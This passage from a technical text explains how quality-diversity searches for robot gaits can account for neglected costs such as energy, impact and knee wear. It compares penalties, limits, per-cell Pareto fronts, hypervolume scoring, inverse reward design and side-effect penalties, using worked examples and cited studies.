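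If the judges don't notice the energy use, the designer could display an energy reading beside the video. But the number is then already available to the program, and adding it directly to the descriptor takes less work and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Judges are more useful for qualities that are visible but hard to define, such as whether a gait looks unsteady.

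## Adding the missing quantity as an objective, a penalty or a constraint

The designer can make the search favour gaits that use little energy, and not just keep them, by subtracting a penalty for energy use from the fitness, rejecting solutions that exceed an energy limit, or making low energy use a separate objective.

### Choosing the weight of a penalty

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the cost from the fitness:

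$$f(x) = \text{distance}(x) - w \cdot \text{energy}(x)$$

The weight $w$ is an exchange rate, the number of metres the designer would give up to save one joule.

Within their cells, the eight invented controllers compare as follows: B, E and H go furthest, A, D and G use the least energy, and A, C and F have the softest footfalls. With this fitness, A beats B when the penalty weight exceeds 2.5 millimetres per joule, D beats E above 2.2, and G beats H above 2.1. The search therefore keeps A, D and G at any weight above 2.5. At any weight below 2.1 it keeps B, E and H, as it would with no penalty.

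A very large weight does no harm here, because distance is the descriptor and A never competes with D or G. A search for a single best controller would select A at any weight above 45 millimetres per joule, which saves energy mainly because A covers only 0.8 metres. If the descriptor leaves out distance, as it did for the six-legged robot, too heavy a penalty could fill the MAP-Elites map with gaits that hardly move.

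Penalising impact instead of energy reveals another problem with weighted sums, which can miss a reasonable compromise however carefully the designer tunes the weight. With a weight above 0.08 metres per body weight, the search keeps A, C and F. No weight makes it keep D, although D goes further than C and lands more softly than E. D comes closest at a weight of 0.075, where it scores 1.44 and C and E both score 1.45.

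### Penalties for material, energy and knee damage

A penalty can also multiply the fitness. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes and scored them by

$$f = \text{distance} \times \left(1 - \frac{c}{c_{\max}}\right)$$

where $c$ is the cost and $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost possible. A robot that used 400 of the 1,000 cubes kept 60 per cent of its distance. The team tried three costs, each in 35 runs: the number of cubes, the number of muscle cubes, and the number of faces where cubes touch. Another 35 runs had no cost.

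The robots used more cubes when there was no penalty, and more passive tissue when muscle was penalised. The muscle penalty made performance significantly worse, but robots travelled similar distances under all four rules. A penalty can therefore change a design substantially without reducing performance much.

The penalties also changed how the robots moved. Some robots jittered, jumped or flapped in the runs with penalties, but none did in the runs without them. A robot that jumps probably lands harder than one that inches along, so penalizing material may have increased the landing impact, which nobody was measuring.

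Multiplying prevents a robot from scoring well by standing still, since zero distance gives zero fitness. But $c_{\max}$ acts as a weight and still has to be chosen. Of the eight controllers, the search keeps A, D and G when the maximum energy $c_{\max}$ is 300 joules, and B, E and H when it is 3,000 joules.

*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* shows how other reward terms can keep an energy penalty from making standing still the best strategy for a four-legged robot. The reward subtracts 0.04 times the motors' mechanical power and 20 times the error in forward speed, then adds a bonus for staying upright equal to 20 times the target speed. For a robot that stands still, the speed penalty cancels the bonus, leaving a reward of zero. A robot that moves at exactly the target speed earns a positive reward if it uses less than 500 joules per metre.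 The trained gaits used 31 to 91, well below that limit if the paper's figures are in joules. Even so, the robot learned to stand still before it learned to walk.

With the same weights throughout, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 metres per second, trot at 0.9 and bounce at 1.5. The table compares the robot's energy use per metre in simulation with that of a conventional controller that doesn't optimise energy directly.

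| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | With energy penalty | Conventional controller |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The saving is large at low speed and almost disappears at high speed. When the team tried to train one network for all speeds from scratch, it learned only to walk and trot, and trotting is inefficient at high speed, so they first trained a separate network for each of the three speeds. MAP-Elites would separate the gaits in a similar way if speed were in the descriptor.

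Even with the energy penalty, the robots learned tilted, unstable gaits in all ten trials on perfectly flat ground, so the team trained them on slightly bumpy ground instead. For rough ground, the team suggests also penalizing impact, because the terrain can quickly damage the robot.

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained 51-centimetre humanoids in simulation to play one-against-one football, then ran the controllers on real robots. Their reward initially left out stress on the knees, which they discovered when fast gaits and kicks made the knee gears fail. They added a penalty for knee torque above 5 newton-metres, summing the peaks over time. They also rewarded an upright posture, because robots that leaned forward walked faster in simulation but often fell over in reality.

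After these changes, the robots rarely broke their knee gears, and they still walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the hand-written controller. This is good evidence that a narrow penalty can prevent a particular kind of damage while keeping walking speed acceptable. But the penalty covered only the knees, and the robots still deteriorated quickly, mainly because their hip joints came loose or their position sensors lost calibration.

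The knee penalty had a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for forward speed and 1,000 for scoring a goal. Haarnoja and colleagues found these weights by an extensive search, and suggest that methods with several objectives or explicit constraints might give better results.

### Rejecting solutions that cost too much

With a constraint, distance can stay as the fitness, and the designer only has to set a limit on impact, not decide how many metres a softer footfall is worth. With a limit of 3 body weights, only A, C and F remain of the eight controllers, one in each cell.

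However, the constraint does not reward forces below the limit. If the limit is 4 body weights, the archive keeps B, D and F, because B and D go slightly further than the gentler A and C. In terms of the theorem on incomplete proxies, the designer has raised the minimum gentleness, but selection can still push every solution down to that minimum. Solutions at the limit leave no margin for measurement error. If a simulator reports only 80 per cent of the true force, a gait that just meets a limit of 3 body weights will hit the real ground with a force of 3.75 body weights.

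Minimal criteria novelty search adds a constraint to novelty search, which doesn't use fitness. A solution is rewarded for novelty only if it meets a minimum standard. In two maze experiments, this method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search, because it didn't spend effort on unproductive new behaviours.

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and robots together and let only those that met a minimum standard reproduce. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful routes through them, so a constraint can still allow a great deal of variety.

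The main objection to a strict limit is that it can remove solutions that would have led to better ones. Suppose the search would have found F by softening G's stride. G has an impact of 5 body weights, so a limit of 3 removes it before it has any offspring, and the cell for 2 to 3 metres may stay empty. The limit can also stop a search from starting. If one random controller in a thousand meets the limit, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 will, which would leave the search with nothing to select.

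The football robots provide some evidence for this objection. While a robot was on the ground, it received a fixed penalty and none of the positive rewards, which is close to a strict rule against lying down. Robots trained from scratch under this rule learned to get up and then stood still. When Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded only goals, the robots rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg. The team solved the problem by teaching the robots to get up and to play as separate skills before combining them. The two rewards also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

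Limits seem to work well when the search can satisfy them from the beginning. Cully and colleagues excluded the postures in which their robot arm hit itself, and still had a map that let the arm recover from most kinds of damage. When the search can't satisfy a limit at first, the designer can start with a loose one and tighten it during the run, or keep solutions that break the limit in a separate archive, where they can have offspring but never count as results, so that G could still lead to F.

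### A Pareto front in each cell

A designer who can't choose a weight or a limit in advance can keep several solutions with different trade-offs and decide later. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Pierrot, Richard and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization*, introduced Multi-Objective MAP-Elites, or MOME, which keeps a Pareto front in every cell. It works like MAP-Elites except in how it chooses parents and decides what to keep:

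1. After picking a filled cell at random, the program picks a parent at random from the front in that cell.
2. It measures every objective for the offspring. If a solution already in the offspring's cell dominates it, the program discards the offspring.
3. Otherwise, it adds the offspring and removes any solutions that the offspring dominates.
4. If the front is already at its maximum size, the offspring replaces a random member.

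One good offspring can displace several solutions, so the archive sometimes shrinks. Pierrot and colleagues define dominance slightly more strictly. A solution has to be better than another on every objective to dominate it, so it can't displace one that it ties with on any objective.

If the objectives are low energy use and low impact, the eight controllers leave these fronts:

| Cell | Kept | Removed |
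|---|---|---|
| 0–1 m | A | B, which A beats on both costs |
| 1–2 m | C, D | E, which C and D beat on both |
| 2–3 m | F, G | H, which F and G beat on both |

The designer can now compare F, which uses 90 joules and has an impact of 2.5 body weights, with G, which uses 70 joules and has an impact of 5. Neither the energy penalty nor the impact limit would have kept both.

This result depends on keeping a separate front in each cell. A has the lowest energy use and the lowest impact of the eight, so a single front for the whole archive would contain only A. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) describes the general aim as finding a front for each region of descriptor space, rather than one across all solutions.

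### The hypervolume score

The usual QD-score can't evaluate an archive of fronts, because a cell no longer has a single fitness. Pierrot and colleagues replace it with hypervolume. The designer chooses a reference point with poor values on every objective. The hypervolume $\Xi$ of a front is the size of the region between that point and the front, which for two objectives is an area. The score for the archive adds up these areas:

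$$\text{MOQD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \Xi(P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the front in cell $i$ and $t$ is the number of cells.

The reference point is 300 joules and 10 body weights. A uses 20 joules and has an impact of 1.5 body weights, so its cell scores $(300 - 20) \times (10 - 1.5) = 2{,}380$. In the middle cell, C alone scores $255 \times 8 = 2{,}040$. D uses 5 joules less than C and has an impact of 3.5, so adding it raises that cell's score by $5 \times 6.5 = 32.5$. The next table compares four possible archives.

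| Archive | QD-score, fitness is distance | Hypervolume, reference 300 J | Hypervolume, reference 100 J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B, E, H | 5.7 | 2,160 | 240 |
| A, D, G | 5.0 | 5,220 | 1,220 |
| A, C, F | 4.8 | 5,995 | 1,195 |
| A, C, D, F, G | 5.0 | 6,128 | 1,328 |

The most wasteful archive has the highest QD-score and by far the lowest hypervolume, so adding the missing quantities to the score shows the damage. However, A, C and F have a higher hypervolume than A, D and G with one reference point and a lower one with the other. The choice of reference point therefore includes a judgement about how much each quantity matters, which is easy to miss. Hypervolume also doesn't measure any quantity that isn't an objective.

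### Tests with speed and energy

Pierrot and colleagues tested MOME on mathematical problems and simulated robots. The trade-offs in its archive as a whole were about as good as those found by established multi-objective algorithms, and its solutions were more varied. But MOME relies on random mutation, which makes slow progress when a controller is a neural network with thousands of weights.

*Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance* (Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully, 2023) introduces an algorithm called MOME-PGX. It produces half of the offspring by ordinary mutation and crossover. For the other half, it learns from past trials which small changes to a network should improve each objective, and makes those changes. If the two objectives are speed and energy use, it changes a quarter of the offspring to increase speed and another quarter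 to use less energy.

The algorithm also favours an even spread of solutions along each front. It is more likely to choose parents whose trade-offs have few close neighbours, and when a front is full it drops a solution from the most crowded part. It always keeps the solutions at the two ends, whereas random replacement in the original MOME could remove the gait that uses the least energy in a cell.

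The team tested four simulated robots. The objectives were forward speed and low energy use, and the descriptor was the share of time each foot spent on the ground. Each run had 128 cells, up to 50 solutions per cell and about a million evaluations. The team repeated every experiment 15 times. MOME-PGX had the highest MOQD-score on all four robots and about twice MOME's score on the two hardest. It matched MOME with 4.3 to 42 times fewer evaluations.

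Janmohamed and colleagues compared MOME-PGX, which keeps a Pareto front over speed and energy, with a single-objective, gradient-based version of MAP-Elites whose fitness was speed plus an energy penalty. They gave the single-objective version 6,400 cells so that both archives could hold the same number of solutions. MOME-PGX found many gaits that were as fast as those of the single-objective search but used less energy. They think speed made up most of the sum, which left too little pressure to save energy, and they note that good weights can be hard to find.

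This is fairly strong evidence that a front can find savings that a poorly chosen penalty misses, but not that fronts are always better. The single-objective search with gradients found better overall trade-offs than the original MOME, so how a search produces offspring can matter more than whether it uses a penalty or a front. A better penalty weight might also have closed the gap with MOME-PGX.

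On three of the robots, gradients for speed alone helped more than gradients for energy alone. The team's explanation is that random mutation finds low-energy gaits fairly easily, which makes sense because a robot can save energy just by moving less. Finding a gait that is both fast and low-energy is harder.

A measure of "energy" can also be incomplete. These experiments measured the size of the motor commands, whereas those with four-legged robots penalised torque multiplied by joint speed. A motor holding a bent leg still under load would count as using energy by the first measure but not by the second, although a real electric motor would draw current and heat up. Neither measure includes the force of the feet hitting the ground.

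### Successors from 2025 and 2026

MOME needs a fixed set of cells, which is awkward when the program learns its own descriptor and the descriptor values keep changing. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025) removes the cells and compares each solution only with those within a set distance in descriptor space. In tests on five robot tasks, this method, MOUR-QD, was competitive with earlier methods on their usual tasks, doubled the MOQD-score on some of them, and did especially well with learned descriptors. A designer can therefore use an encoder to discover kinds of variety that nobody listed in advance, while selecting directly for low energy use and low impact.

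*Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) extends CMA-MAE, the quality-diversity algorithm that stalled on long descriptors, to several objectives. The extended method needs only a score for the whole trial, whereas MOME-PGX can be used only when the task breaks down into steps with a reward for each. The new method therefore suits quantities such as the highest impact in a trial, which don't divide naturally into steps.

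*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) applies MOME, among other methods, to similar trade-offs in chemistry. In its example, MOME keeps two molecules in the same cell, one with better optical properties but poor energy and the other with moderate optical properties but excellent energy.

An objective can also represent doubt about a measurement. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) describes a search that can't test new sequences and so relies on a model's predictions. Its objectives are the predicted performance and the model's certainty about that prediction, much as the earlier work on a four-legged robot selected for both simulated distance and a small predicted error. The paper warns that the model's reliability limits the benefit of any multi-objective method. If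 the model predicts impact wrongly but with high certainty, a front will preserve the error.

Some methods with "multi-objective" in their names treat novelty and fitness as the two objectives. Others, like the one in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, recast the ordinary quality-diversity task as a large set of objectives that together cover the behaviour space. Neither approach adds a missing cost such as energy use, which affects the search only if the designer has put it into the fitness or the descriptor.

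### Why more objectives weaken selection

If the designer adds distance as a third objective, the archive keeps all eight controllers. B now survives because it goes further than A, and E and H survive because they go furthest in their cells. H uses almost four times as much energy as G and has nearly twice the impact, but its 0.4-metre advantage in distance is enough to keep it in the archive. When MOME picks a parent, there is a 39 per cent chance that it picks B, E or H. With only energy and impact as objectives, that chance would be zero.

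The general reason is simple. If two solutions have $m$ unrelated objectives and no ties, the chance that either dominates the other is

$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m = 2^{1-m}$$

If objectives are unrelated, the chance that one of two random solutions dominates the other is 100 per cent with one objective, 50 with two, 25 with three and about 0.2 with ten. Among 50 random solutions, the non-dominated front would contain on average one solution with one objective, 4.5 with two and 10.9 with three. Real objectives are seldom unrelated. Adding an objective weakens selection less than these figures suggest if it tends to improve along with the others, and more if it conflicts with them.

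A designer who cares about ten quantities therefore shouldn't make them all objectives. Janmohamed and colleagues describe an alternative called Multi-Criteria Exploration, which keeps one solution per cell and favours solutions that are balanced across all the objectives. This restores the pressure to improve but assumes that every objective is equally important. Limits can also help. For example, adding an impact limit of 5 body weights to the three objectives removes controllers E and H and keeps the other six.

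### Costs that nobody has listed

Penalties, limits and fronts all require somebody to name the cost. Two ideas from reinforcement learning try to protect things the designer never mentioned.

Inverse reward design treats the score that the designer wrote as evidence about the true objective. It assumes that the score worked well in the conditions the designer had in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to infer which true objectives would explain it:

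$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated}) \propto P(\text{stated} \mid \text{true}, \text{conditions})\,P(\text{true})$$

For example, suppose a designer chose distance as the score while testing robots on a padded floor, where no gait could do any damage. Distance would have worked equally well there whether or not the designer cared about impact, so if both possibilities were equally likely before we knew the score, they still are. A cautious program should therefore avoid hard footfalls when the robot moves to a concrete floor.

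Now suppose the tests took place on concrete, and that a designer who cares about impact would leave it out of the score one time in ten, while one who doesn't care would leave it out nine times in ten. The omission then lowers the chance that this designer cares from 50 to 10 per cent. That inference is reasonable if the designer is careful, but dangerous if the designer is forgetful, since forgetting a cost is the problem at issue. Impact also has to be among the possible costs the program considers, but if it considers too many, caution may rule out every gait.

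Side-effect penalties discourage changes to the world that the task doesn't require. One version, relative reachability, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as doing nothing:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{z \in S} \max\bigl(0,\; R(s', z) - R(s, z)\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the baseline state, $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s, z)$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $z$.

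For example, a robot whose battery is full or empty and whose gears are intact or broken has four possible states. It can recharge its battery but can't repair its gears. If it breaks its gears, it can no longer reach the two states with intact gears, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it only drains its battery, it can still reach all four states, and the penalty is zero as long as $R$ ignores the time needed to recharge. The method would therefore discourage a gait that breaks the gears, even if nobody had explicitly penalized gear damage, but it wouldn't discourage wasting electricity.

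The penalty depends heavily on how the designer describes the world. If the simulator doesn't model gear damage, broken and intact gears are the same state, so breaking them adds no penalty. If it distinguishes a thousand positions of a nearby chair, moving the chair may add a larger penalty than breaking the gears. The baseline matters too, because a penalty for any difference from doing nothing also applies to the outcomes the task is meant to produce. A real environment also has far too many states to check one by one, and the designer still has to choose a weight for the penalty.

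Researchers developed both methods for agents that choose actions, so using them to decide which gaits enter an archive would be a new application. The methods could still help when the simulator models irreversible damage that the designer forgot to measure. Designers of walking robots already know about energy, wear and impact, so measuring these directly is simpler and more reliable.

### Choosing between the remedies

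The best way to add a missing quantity depends on what the designer knows about it. Electricity has a price, so a penalty suits energy use. A gear may survive any force below a certain level and fail above it, which calls for a constraint set somewhat below that level to allow for simulator error. If the designer can't yet judge whether a softer footfall is worth 20 joules, it makes sense to treat both quantities as objectives, keep the Pareto front and choose after seeing the gaits. A quantity belongs in the descriptor when solutions at several levels of it would be useful, for instance when a robot may need a slow gait that uses little energy on one day and a fast one that uses more on another.

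A designer could also combine these remedies, for example by rejecting gaits that would break the knees, keeping a Pareto front on energy and impact, and putting speed in the descriptor. The table shows how each remedy affects the eight controllers when distance is already in the descriptor.

| Remedy | When to use it | Controllers kept | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add energy to the descriptor | Several levels of the cost are useful | A, B, D, E, G, H | Doesn't favour low cost, and multiplies the cells |
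| Penalise energy, at more than 2.5 mm per joule | The designer knows the exchange rate | A, D, G | A poor weight has little effect or rewards inactivity |
| Limit impact to 3 body weights | Harm begins at a known level | A, C, F | Can remove useful intermediate steps |
| Keep a front on energy and impact | The designer wants to compare trade-offs first | A, C, D, F, G | Needs a larger archive, and selection weakens with each objective |
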